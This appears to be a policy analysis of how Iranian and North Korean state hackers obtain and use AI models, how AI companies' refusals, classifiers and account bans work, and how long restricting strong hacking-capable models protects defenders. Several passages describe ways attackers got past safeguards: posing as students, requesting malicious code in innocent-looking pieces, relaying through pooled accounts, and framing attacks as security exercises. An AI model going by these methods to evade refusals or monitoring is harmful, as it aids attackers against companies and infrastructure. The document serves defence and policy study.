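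Trials could also understate a practiced unit's gain. Skilled hackers can recognize a model's mistakes, like the useless passwords that Claude reported to its Chinese users in 2025, while a novice might waste days on them. Skilled hackers can also make more use of the time they save. A team that runs ten fake-recruiter campaigns a year might run thirty if a model wrote most of the messages, and at the same success rate per campaign it would break into three times as many companies. A trial that gives every participant one task can't detect that kind of gain.

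### More reach or just more speed?

The most ambitious official claim for AI comes from Google and appears in the headline of Townsend (2026), *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. The article covers the September report by Google Threat Intelligence Group, which found that both criminals and state hackers increasingly use AI to automate and scale up their attacks.

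The NCSC is more reserved. In May 2025 it judged that AI would "almost certainly" keep making parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it expects more speed, scale and efficiency but thinks attackers' goals are unlikely to change much. On November 24, it reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, mostly through agentic attack frameworks such as ARTEX. It said the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that basic good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

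The two positions are closer than they seem. The NCSC also credits the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures and cost little. And "reach" may refer only to scale, meaning that a small group can now attack as many targets as a large agency. The positions would differ if weak groups began breaking into well-defended targets that they could not breach before.

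For Iran and North Korea, the public record so far fits the NCSC's reading better. North Korea's largest thefts still depend on deceiving employees, and Iran's wartime attacks mostly used stolen identities and exposed equipment. Neither country is reported to have done anything that required a skill it lacked before AI.

The tests of late 2026 are a reason not to rely too heavily on the record of real attacks. A week after its cautious account of ARTEX, the NCSC called the Zero Energy results "a significant step up in cyber capability". It thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet basic security standards, though it expects that defenders could detect such attacks. No hackers are yet known to have used a model this strong with its safeguards off, so the record mostly describes weaker models.

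The NCSC's November statements are also consistent with AI mostly replacing older tools. In early November, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported more attacks that used AI. These statements would both be true if many attackers had switched from ordinary scripts to AI agents, or if a real increase in attacks, which the NCSC expects, had only just begun.

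### Can speed and scale be enough?

Attacking faster helps less when defenders are slow to fix their software, because even a slow attacker finds many of them still exposed. Suppose that every 30 days, half of the companies still exposed to a flaw fix it. An attacker who needs 20 days to prepare finds 63 percent of the originally exposed companies still vulnerable, and one who needs a single day finds 98 percent. If AI cuts preparation from 20 days to one, the attacker prepares 20 times faster, but the number of potential victims grows by only about half.

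Attackers gain much more from speed when defenders patch quickly. If half of the companies still exposed fix the flaw every two days, the 20-day attacker finds about one in a thousand still vulnerable, and the one-day attacker finds 71 percent. Companies that were safe because they patched within a week or two therefore lose the most from faster attackers. That is presumably why the NCSC now asks for fixes to internet-facing systems within hours.

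Reaching more targets helps attackers most when defenders are slow to fix flaws. If a flaw exposes 10,000 companies and 6,300 still haven't fixed it when the attack begins, a team with enough people to exploit 100 of them is limited by its staff. An AI system that let the same team handle 2,000 would give it 20 times as many victims without any new technique. Iran's Mint Sandstorm subgroup may have been in this position in 2023, when it broke into some networks and then left them alone. Many defenders do seem slow. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in June that significant incidents still happened because "the fundamentals are not in place", according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The NCSC expects attackers to use AI against known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028.

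Attacking everyone at once through the same flaw helps a thief more than a spy agency that wants a few particular networks, and it makes defenders fix the flaw sooner.

The same arithmetic applies to deceiving people. Binance stopped 57 attempts and missed one. If each attempt had a 1 in 58 chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 40 percent with 29 attempts, 63 percent with 58, and 87 percent with 116. So if AI had let North Korea double its attempts on Binance from 29 to 58, its chance of a $6.3 billion theft would have risen by more than half, even if no single attempt was any better. Real attempts aren't independent or equally good, and Binance presumably learned something from each one it caught, so the true effect of doubling would probably be smaller. Nobody has published the number of attempts for earlier years, so we can't tell whether it grew.

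## How do these states get AI models, and do refusals and account bans stop them?

AI has helped Iranian and North Korean hackers mostly by letting them do more, which requires steady access to a model. They usually get it by opening ordinary accounts under false identities. Refusals and account bans have slowed them down and exposed some of their operations, but neither country's hackers have stopped using AI. OpenAI closed Kimsuky's accounts in February 2024, but the Kimsuky operator whose server Genians later studied was still asking ChatGPT questions.

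### Five routes to a model

| Route | Known users | Who can see the use | Who could close the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account under a false identity | Iran, North Korea and many others | The company that runs the model | The same company |
| Reseller or shared relay | Chinese groups, criminals | The reseller; the company sees only the reseller's accounts | The company, one account at a time |
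| Stolen account or key | Criminals, an activist | The company, but under the victim's name | The victim or the company |
| Chinese hosted service | Chinese groups, many users of ARTEX | The Chinese company | The Chinese company or government |
| Open-weight model on the hackers' own machines | Kimsuky | Nobody, unless the machines are exposed | Nobody, once they have the file |

False identities are the best-documented route for both countries. Iran's propaganda staff got past Anthropic's block on their country with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from. In the influence operations it removed, Anthropic also saw users switch between accounts and connect through other companies' services to hide their IP addresses.

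In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a Chinese group that tried to use a public script to open premium accounts and immediately cancel them. The script could supposedly pass the checks that a customer is a real person. Another Chinese group pooled accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI behind a single relay. Banning one account leaves the others working, and one operator's habits are hard to pick out when many people's requests come through the same relay. If scripts open accounts as fast as companies close them, the pool never shrinks. Google suggests that AI companies look for the network traces such relays leave. Iranian and North Korean hackers could download the same software.

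Buying access from a reseller is risky. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their logins. Xanthorox, a criminal AI service, claimed to have its own model but relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Hackers who pay for a service like that may wrongly think they have escaped the big companies' monitoring.

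Stolen access gives hackers better cover because their requests appear under the victim's name, and the victim pays the bill. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys, the codes that let a program use a model, and a criminal group used one victim's key for about three weeks. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the average underground price of such stolen accounts more than doubled during the year. It also describes an intruder who got into a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and asked for more graphics hardware to run them.

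The higher prices could mean that bans have made accounts scarcer or that more criminals want them. Either way, many attackers still prefer to pay for a monitored commercial model rather than run a free one themselves.

Iranian and North Korean hackers don't appear among the published cases of stolen AI keys, though a suspected North Korean group did something similar by abusing its victims' own coding assistants.

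American companies can't see how attackers use Chinese services. Two North Korean groups use ARTEX, and the FBI reported that attackers mostly connect it to DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek could close accounts on its own service, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it does. Some Chinese models are open-weight, so another company may be running them. Fancy Bear's malware reached Alibaba's Qwen through Hugging Face, which could have cut the connection, while Alibaba could not.

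Hackers can therefore fully hide their use of an open-weight model only by running it on their own machines. Ollama, one of the programs on Kimsuky's server, can run models from Meta, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, according to Genians. Google can ban a hacker from Gemini but cannot control that hacker's copy of Gemma, its open-weight model. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledged in November 2025 that there was no direct way to prevent attackers from developing their own AI tools, and said it monitored the criminal market for them.

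### What regional blocks and sanctions add

A regional block rejects connections from addresses in a listed country, and sometimes phone numbers and payment cards from there too. Sanctions add legal risk for anyone who knowingly sells to the listed state or helps it pay. Both are less effective against state hacking units, which tend to have money and contacts abroad, than against people who have neither. North Korea has IT workers and accomplices in other countries, and its hackers were getting around regional blocks in 2013. That year, Rapid7 cut off connections from North Korean addresses, and the same account reconnected from elsewhere.

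Blocking a whole country may even help its state hackers hide. An Iranian student who wants help with homework also has to use a VPN and a foreign phone number, so those signs don't distinguish a Revolutionary Guards contractor from thousands of ordinary Iranians. If the student could sign up openly, customers who hid their location would stand out more. But a company that opened its service to Iran would also serve contractors who didn't hide, and might be breaking the law.

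Sanctions probably matter more for models that hackers run themselves, because North Korea has trouble importing the chips needed to run the largest ones. If it rents servers abroad instead, the company that owns them can cut off its access.

### How the safeguards on a hosted model work

Google lists three protections for Gemini: classifiers, protections inside the model, and disabling malicious accounts. Other large AI companies use much the same combination. A request for help with a password-stealing program would meet the safeguards in roughly this order:

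1. The model itself may refuse. During training, the developer gives it many sample requests and rewards it for declining the harmful ones and helping with the rest. The finished model has no list of banned topics to check. It has a learned tendency to decline certain kinds of request, which depends on how the request reads, including whatever the user says about who is asking and why.
2. A classifier scores the exchange. This is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model, that rates each request, and often the answer as well, for signs of misuse. Above a chosen score, the system blocks the answer or flags it for review. Developers can update a classifier without retraining the main model, and a false story that gets past the model may not get past the classifier.
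3. Investigators and monitoring software look at the whole account. They can compare weeks of requests with the customer's addresses, payments and links to other accounts. Outside tips help here, as when Microsoft told OpenAI about activity from infrastructure it had linked to known hackers.
4. The company bans the account and any others it can connect to it.
5. The company shares what it learned. It can send the hackers' server addresses, web domains and traces of malware to other companies and to governments, which search their own records. It can also use the case to improve its own classifiers and its model. Google says it did this after APT42 and other state groups misused Gemini in late 2025, so that the model would refuse similar requests.

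Refusals and classifiers work within seconds but are based on little more than the conversation. Account monitoring uses far more evidence, but hackers may get months of help before it detects them.

### How Iranian and North Korean users fared

| Who | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, APT42 | Help building hacking tools | Triggered Gemini's safety responses, but the group still got some help; Google disabled the accounts |
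| Iran, APT42 | Personas, research and translation | Gemini helped; Google disabled the accounts |
| Iran, MuddyWater | Help with a script | The script exposed the group's server, and Google disrupted the campaign |
| Iran, state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans and fake personas | Claude helped; Anthropic removed the accounts |
| North Korea, UNC2970 | Research on defense companies, jobs and salaries | Gemini helped; Google disabled the accounts |
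| North Korea, Coral Sleet | New malware | The group got past a model's safeguards |
| North Korea, IT workers | Job applications and everyday office help | Models helped; OpenAI and Anthropic banned accounts |

Direct requests for malware mostly failed at first. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) reports that in early 2025 state hackers, including those from Iran and North Korea, largely could not get past Gemini's safeguards. Some attackers copied publicly circulating tricks to ask for ransomware or ways around Google's account checks, but these attempts also failed.

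Other attackers got past refusals. Google Threat Intelligence Group described some who posed as students to make a request sound innocent. Microsoft reported that by March 2026, Coral Sleet had gotten around a language model's safeguards and used the model to create new malware. These findings come from different companies and concern different models, so they don't prove that refusals got weaker over time. But they suggest that a patient professional may get past safeguards that stop someone using a copied trick.

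A refusal can also change what a hacker or propagandist produces without ending the operation. Anthropic describes a Russian operation in the Central African Republic in which a propagandist asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist switched to writing about anonymous sources. When Claude objected to political criteria in a scoring system for the operation's staff, the propagandist gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring.

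Bans often came late. Two Iranian operators had used Claude for about a year and profiled 6,388 people with it by the time Anthropic described their work. Bans also didn't reliably end a group's use of AI. Google reported in February 2026 that it had disabled APT42's accounts, but by September the group was using AI models to help build infrastructure for its attacks, perhaps through new accounts or another company's model.

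Safeguards may work better on the strongest models. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but it found none on the more powerful Fable and Mythos models except for one attempt at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model to copy its abilities. Anthropic says that safeguards on Fable and Mythos greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful hacking tasks. But hackers may also have had little need for the stronger models, since Russian spies automated much of their work with the weaker ones, and Anthropic can only count the misuse it detects.

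Every result here comes from companies reporting on their own safeguards, and the companies choose which cases to publish. The results leave out hackers who were never caught.

### Honest and dishonest users ask for the same things

Most of these hackers' requests to AI models are legal and ordinary. A North Korean IT worker who needs help answering a colleague's email makes the same request as an honest employee, and Microsoft points out that only the purpose is different. Google said that UNC2970's research on jobs and salaries blurred the distinction between routine professional research and preparation for an attack. Another North Korean group, UNC1069, used Gemini to learn about cryptocurrency and to research the data that wallet applications store, which a programmer building a wallet would also ask about.

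Coding requests are also hard to judge, because hackers can ask for code in harmless pieces. Mandiant says that state hackers did this in early 2025 and put the pieces together later. HONESTCUE, a malicious program, sent Gemini requests for code using a prompt that Google said would probably not look malicious to anyone who didn't know where it came from.

Because hackers are rare among a model's users, even a good classifier will mostly flag honest people. Suppose a company receives 100 million coding requests a day and 1,000 of them come from state hackers. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the hackers' requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others would flag 900 requests from hackers and about 100,000 from everyone else. Fewer than one flagged request in a hundred would come from a hacker. Blocking all the flagged requests would annoy many customers, and investigating them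 all would take a very large staff.

Looking at whole accounts helps a great deal. If the company investigates only accounts with at least three flags in ten requests, it will investigate almost all of the hackers' accounts but only about one in eight million honest ones, assuming an honest account's flags are independent of one another.

Not everyone who triggers an AI company's misuse flags is an attacker. A professional who tests banks' defenses asks about break-ins all day and would trigger flags constantly. An AI company can't simply refuse such customers, because defenders would lose the help while attackers went elsewhere. It can ask them to prove who they are, but then their accounts become worth stealing. Anthropic has already seen criminals try to reach restricted models through AI vendors and trusted-access programs. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies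 in roughly four days to get an unreleased Claude model, but he did not get it.

The account rule also can't catch hackers whose requests all look ordinary, because no threshold will single out an IT worker whose emails are flagged no more often than anyone else's. The company then has to rely on other evidence, such as a shared address or a tip. OpenAI, for example, used Microsoft's and Google's published findings to spot North Korean IT workers.

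### Is it better to ban hackers or to watch them?

One view is that safeguards on hosted models are valuable even when hackers sometimes get around them, because they make hacking harder and let defenders see what the hackers are doing. The opposing view is that safeguards drive the most serious hackers to models that nobody monitors, so defenders see only the careless ones.

The expense of accounts is a weak deterrent for North Korea. A unit that needed 100 premium accounts at $200 a month each would spend $240,000 a year, while the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates that North Korea stole more than $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024. The delays and interruptions that bans cause matter more, but a script that opens accounts automatically can reduce them. The expense would probably matter more to a small Iranian contractor.

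The argument that defenders gain intelligence when these groups use hosted models is much stronger. MuddyWater revealed the address of its control server to Google. Iranian propagandists told Claude where they worked. A group that Google couldn't identify used Gemini to look for particular email accounts, and Google soon saw it send phishing emails to all of them in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defense sector. Anthropic notes that a social network usually notices a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating, while an AI company may see it during planning. Defenders would have learned none of this from the models if these users had run them on their own machines.

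Hackers also learn from bans. A group that loses its accounts after pasting its own server address into a chatbot will probably be more careful next time. The groups that learn fastest are likely to be the most capable, so the hackers who keep revealing themselves may increasingly be the least dangerous. A company may also lose track of a group after each ban. If it recognizes a returning group's new accounts half the time, the chance that it is still following the group after three bans is one in eight.

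Kimsuky was found using local models after OpenAI had closed the group's accounts, which might mean that bans drive hackers away from commercial models. If the ban was the reason, we would expect Kimsuky to use its local models for requests that a commercial model might refuse.

However, the logs show that the operator asked ChatGPT how to switch off a feature of Microsoft's antivirus software, a question that a safeguard might catch. His keystrokes don't show whether he got an answer. Kimsuky had also collected software components for calling OpenAI's commercial services from its own programs. Msty, one of its three local programs, can switch between local models and hosted ones such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

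Secrecy explains Kimsuky's setup better than account bans do. The group had locally configured the feature that lets a model search a user's own documents. Reuters' *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026) noted that local tools let a group process documents without sending them to an outside company. A spy agency would want that for stolen files even if no AI company had banned it, and many hospitals and law firms want the same privacy for their own files.

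Kimsuky's use of GitHub also suggests that it doesn't leave a service merely because the owner can watch it. Genians traces the group's practice of storing attack scripts and malware on such code-hosting sites back to a campaign exposed in 2023. GitHub can close the accounts, and somebody has since revoked an access token that the hackers had built into one of their scripts. The group kept using GitHub anyway, presumably because traffic to a popular site attracts little attention.

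Kimsuky's server gives little support to the view that bans drove the group to local models, but it isn't clear evidence that monitoring works either. The operator had moved his most sensitive use, searching through documents, to local models, where OpenAI couldn't see it. OpenAI could still have learned about his technical problems, but probably not about what he had stolen. The evidence also comes from one server studied by one firm, so it can't show what the group's other operators do.

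AI companies have options between banning a hacker and helping one. Google uses defenses against distillation that make its answers less useful for training a copy of its model. A company could in principle give a hacker less useful answers too, or leave the account open for a few weeks while it warns the likely victims. But leaving the account open gives the hacker more help, and a company that knowingly serves a sanctioned state may face legal trouble.

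How long a company should wait before banning an account depends mostly on what the model is doing. A group that uses a chatbot to translate emails would lose little from a ban, since translation is available everywhere. Its messages may also reveal whom it plans to attack, so watching for a few weeks could be more useful than a ban. If the model is running the break-ins itself, each extra day may mean another victim, and the company should close the account at once. By that standard, most of the Iranian and North Korean use described so far was worth watching for a while. APT45's thousands of prompts for checking exploits come closest to justifying an immediate ban, because every answer could add a working exploit to the group's stock.

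## How much time does restricting a strong model buy?

Restricting a strong model gave defenders about five months in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and gave only selected defenders access. At the end of August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that also builds such exploits. Anthropic's own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), treats that release as the end of the head start. Defenders have a little longer against a state that still has to learn to use such a model.

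### A simple estimate

Let *g* be the months until an open-weight model matches the restricted one, and *l* the months until the state gets the restricted model illicitly, for example through a stolen account. Let *a* be the absorption lag, here the months the state then needs to use the model in a real operation. Hackers will take whichever route opens first, so

protected time = min(*g*, *l*) + *a*

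where min(*g*, *l*) is the smaller of the two. Restriction works if the protected time is longer than *d*, the months defenders need to fix what the model can find.

If *g* is 6, *l* is 9 and *a* is 3, the open-weight model arrives after six months and the hackers need three more to put it to use, so defenders have nine months. These numbers are illustrative, and the table shows other values.

| Case | *g* | *l* | *a* | Protected time |
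|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 9 | 3 | 9 months |
| Open-weight models catch up faster | 4 | 9 | 3 | 7 months |
| Open-weight models catch up slowly | 12 | 9 | 3 | 12 months |
| The company guards its model better | 6 | 12 | 3 | 9 months |
| Hackers get an account early | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 months |
| Hackers can use the model at once | 6 | 9 | 0 | 6 months |
| Fast catch-up and immediate use | 4 | 9 | 0 | 4 months |

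If defenders need eight months, they finish in time in the starting case but not if *g* falls to 4 or *a* falls to 0. Better guarding adds no time in the fourth row, because the hackers can already download an equivalent model by then.

Restricting the model gives defenders min(*g*, *l*) of extra time, which is six months here. They would have had the other three of the nine months even if the company had sold the model to everyone without safeguards, because the hackers needed that long to learn it.

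Uncertainty about *g* and *l* shortens the estimate. Suppose the two are independent, with *g* equally likely to be 4 or 8 and *l* equally likely to be 6 or 12. Their averages are still 6 and 9, but the smaller of *g* and *l* is 5.5 on average, because the delay ends as soon as either route opens.

A competitor can also shorten *l*. In tests by AISI, the British testing body, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 3 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 within about a month of the Mythos announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Hackers who could get past OpenAI's safeguards no longer needed Anthropic's model, so *l* measures how well the safeguards on the least guarded model of that strength keep them out.

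### How long before an open-weight model catches up?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each open-weight model's files became public the first proprietary model with the same score on a general index was publicly available. Several leading open-weight models were two to six months behind at release. The best, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its files came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the gap keeps growing until the next strong open-weight release.

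The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026, but its collection of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months. Barry based the hacking figure on GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave an earlier estimate of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

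AISI's range is wide because the lag depends on the task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched a four-month-old Claude model on short hacking tasks. In long simulated attacks, it only matched a Claude model nearly seven months old, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on hacking.

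A large gap can close within a few months. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had no full successes in 41 tests of writing exploits for Chrome's code engine, while the best American models averaged 20 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its successor, K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's files in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

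These figures could be too short for two reasons. First, developers may train their models toward well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Second, Raschka counts only models that the public could use, which leaves out any time when selected defenders had a model to themselves. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) also reports that the best closed models are still much better at turning partial progress into a finished attack. About five months is a reasonable value of *g* for most hacking tasks, and the gap is probably longer for the hardest ones.

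### Why the absorption lag may shrink to nothing

North Korean hackers took about three months to start using ARTEX, but it was a new kind of tool for them. A group that already uses ARTEX can connect a stronger model to it and keep its servers, instructions and habits. It might need a few days to check that the new model works, which would make *a* practically zero.

Onyx Sleet is probably close to that point, because it already uses ARTEX and has had a model check known exploits in bulk. Iran is harder to judge. If its hackers use AI mostly for emails and scripts, a model that finds new software flaws won't help them much until someone there builds a way to test the results and choose targets.

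The main practical obstacle is the model's size. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts K3.1 Pro in the class of models with 3 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). No ordinary office computer can run a model that large, so North Korea would probably need to rent hardware.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a privately run open-weight model is the bigger danger because attackers can use it throughout an operation, with a few people supervising teams of hacking agents. That fits what outsiders have seen of North Korea's hackers, who have gained more from steady help with ordinary work than from any single new skill. Restricting the strongest model does not prevent this help, since weaker models already provide it.

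### How long do defenders need?

Defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix and get everyone to install it. AI has made the first step much faster. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for sharing Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The blogger jyn wrote in September that the hard part left was deploying the fixes.

The time this takes varies widely. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Fixes for industrial equipment take months to produce, and customers then have to install them. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* notes that Anthropic itself thought securing critical infrastructure might take years.

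Suppose that defenders need two months to find a flaw and one month to write the fix, and that half of the remaining users install it each month. About 4.3 months after the fix is released, only 5 percent are still exposed, so *d* is a little over seven months. With nine months of protected time, under 2 percent of users are exposed when the hackers are ready, compared with 12.5 percent with six months.

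This calculation is too optimistic, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* with GLM-5.3, which anyone could download by then. Mozilla publishes the code of its Firefox fixes before the update reaches users. The researchers gave the model only what was public when each Firefox version came out, and at most 48 hours to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer.

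GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, at about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Preparing the experiment cost over $100,000 in total, and similar spending on Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla has since fixed it, so later attacks of this kind should be harder.

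In the example above, the fix becomes public in month three. Within days, rather than in month nine, a state that already runs a model like GLM-5.3 could be attacking defenders who have not installed the fix. Restriction therefore mostly gives defenders time to find flaws and write fixes. After that, their safety depends on how fast they install updates, and another month of restriction helps them very little.

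When many fixes arrive at once, each one also takes longer to install. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws in October that strained security responders. Lambert, an advocate of open models, took the strain as a sign that the system was working, because more people were busy fixing things. Lambert may be right about the direction, but the strain also means that finding flaws faster won't shorten *d* in proportion.

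### What companies and governments tried in 2026

Some developers give vetted defenders access to a strong model first. Anthropic put more than $100 million behind one such program, Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar one called Daybreak. Z.ai tried a much shorter version. On August 14 it announced that GLM-5.3 was good enough at hacking to justify holding back the model's files for two weeks while selected security partners had access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By the estimate above, the delay gained two weeks.

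After that, hackers faced few obstacles. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, but the same techniques didn't work on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from such a comparison, but Ament and colleagues also met no refusals when they described their attacks as a security exercise.

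**Identity-checked access.** *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that by August, OpenAI and Anthropic required organizations to register before using their models that are best at writing exploits. Registration lets in more defenders than a hand-picked list, but each new customer is another account to steal, so admitting more customers probably shortens *l*.

On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, days after their release. They returned on July 1, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. The order could add at most 19 days to *l*. It added nothing to *g*, because Chinese companies went on training their own models. Defenders also lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 while the order lasted.

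Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days into the order. Cyber Security News said this challenged the idea that blocking American models keeps adversaries from getting similar abilities. That was premature in June, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 no better at hacking than a Claude model from February, but the argument was much stronger by the end of August.

**Removing hacking skills from an open-weight model.** Moonshot took material about cyberattacks out of K3.1 Pro's training before the open release. In Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws are:

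| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. That loss equals only about 16 days of progress at the pace of Moonshot's models, which gained 57 points in the 99 days between the releases of K3 and K3.1 Pro.

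Even those 16 days disappear if hackers use DeepSeek's model, which scored higher. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what free models can do, and by its own test it succeeded. The same method could raise *g* if every developer of strong open-weight models adopted it, but one developer that refused would undo the effect. Someone with the files for Moonshot's model and suitable data could also presumably teach it what Moonshot left out.

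### Which attackers do safety frameworks plan for?

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which model abilities they consider dangerous and what protections those abilities require. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was unusually clear about which attackers it was meant to stop. Its standard for guarding a dangerous model's files covered criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It left out state programs that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with new attack methods or a recruited insider.

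Iran and North Korea fall on both sides of that line, depending on how they attack. Iran's Mint Sandstorm hackers, who tried public exploits on any unpatched system, would count as untargeted, while the North Koreans who spent five months deceiving Binance engineers would count as targeted. Engineers at AI companies also get messages from recruiters, so a framework that sets aside targeted state operations leaves out the kind of attack that North Korea does best.

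North Korea would have trouble running the largest models, which makes the theft of model files less alarming than it seems. It could still sell the files or steal an employee's access to a model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 classifies models by their abilities and doesn't divide attackers by country. It counts a model as highly capable in hacking if, for example, the model can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It allows OpenAI to adjust its protections if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. That makes sense if protections exist only to keep an ability scarce, but it means one lax release can weaken safeguards elsewhere.

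### Who should get the model first?

The best argument for restriction is that the head start repeats with each new model. If defenders always get the model first, attackers work with abilities that defenders have had for about five months, and a flaw that defenders fixed in that time stays fixed. AISI calls the gap "preparation time" for this reason. A company can also loosen a restriction later, but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

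Restriction might make *g* longer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 was weak at writing exploits because it had learned partly from the answers of American models, which refuse such requests. If so, the effect was short-lived, since three months later K3.1 Pro more than doubled K3's score on Moonshot's test. Governments could also try to lengthen *g* by banning the release of open-weight models. Washington debated such a ban but declined it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). An American ban wouldn't have applied to Z.ai or Moonshot.

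One argument for giving all defenders access is that Glasswing leaves out organizations that attackers target. Iran's recent targets include water utilities and a medical technology company. They benefit when Glasswing's members fix widely used software, but the members aren't checking these organizations' networks for bad settings or old passwords. The organizations may also be unwilling to send details of their weaknesses to an American AI company. They could run an open-weight model privately and cheaply. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude models in its comparison.

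In June, Uren (2026) went further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He read a joint warning by the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as a sign that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these abilities from attackers. No one can in the long run, but five months was still long enough to find 10,000 flaws.

The disagreement depends mostly on *l*. Defenders outside the list can use an equivalent model only after *g* months, while the hackers are ready after min(*g*, *l*) + *a*. If *g* is 6, *l* is 9 and *a* is 3, these defenders get the model three months before the hackers use it. If *l* is instead 1 and *a* is 0, the hackers are ready five months before these defenders, so restriction has hurt the people it was meant to protect.

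For the strongest models, *l* has probably been fairly long, since Anthropic had detected almost no misuse of Fable and Mythos by August. So the companies were probably right to restrict these models at first. They have much less reason to keep refusing honest security teams once anyone can download a model like GLM-5.3.
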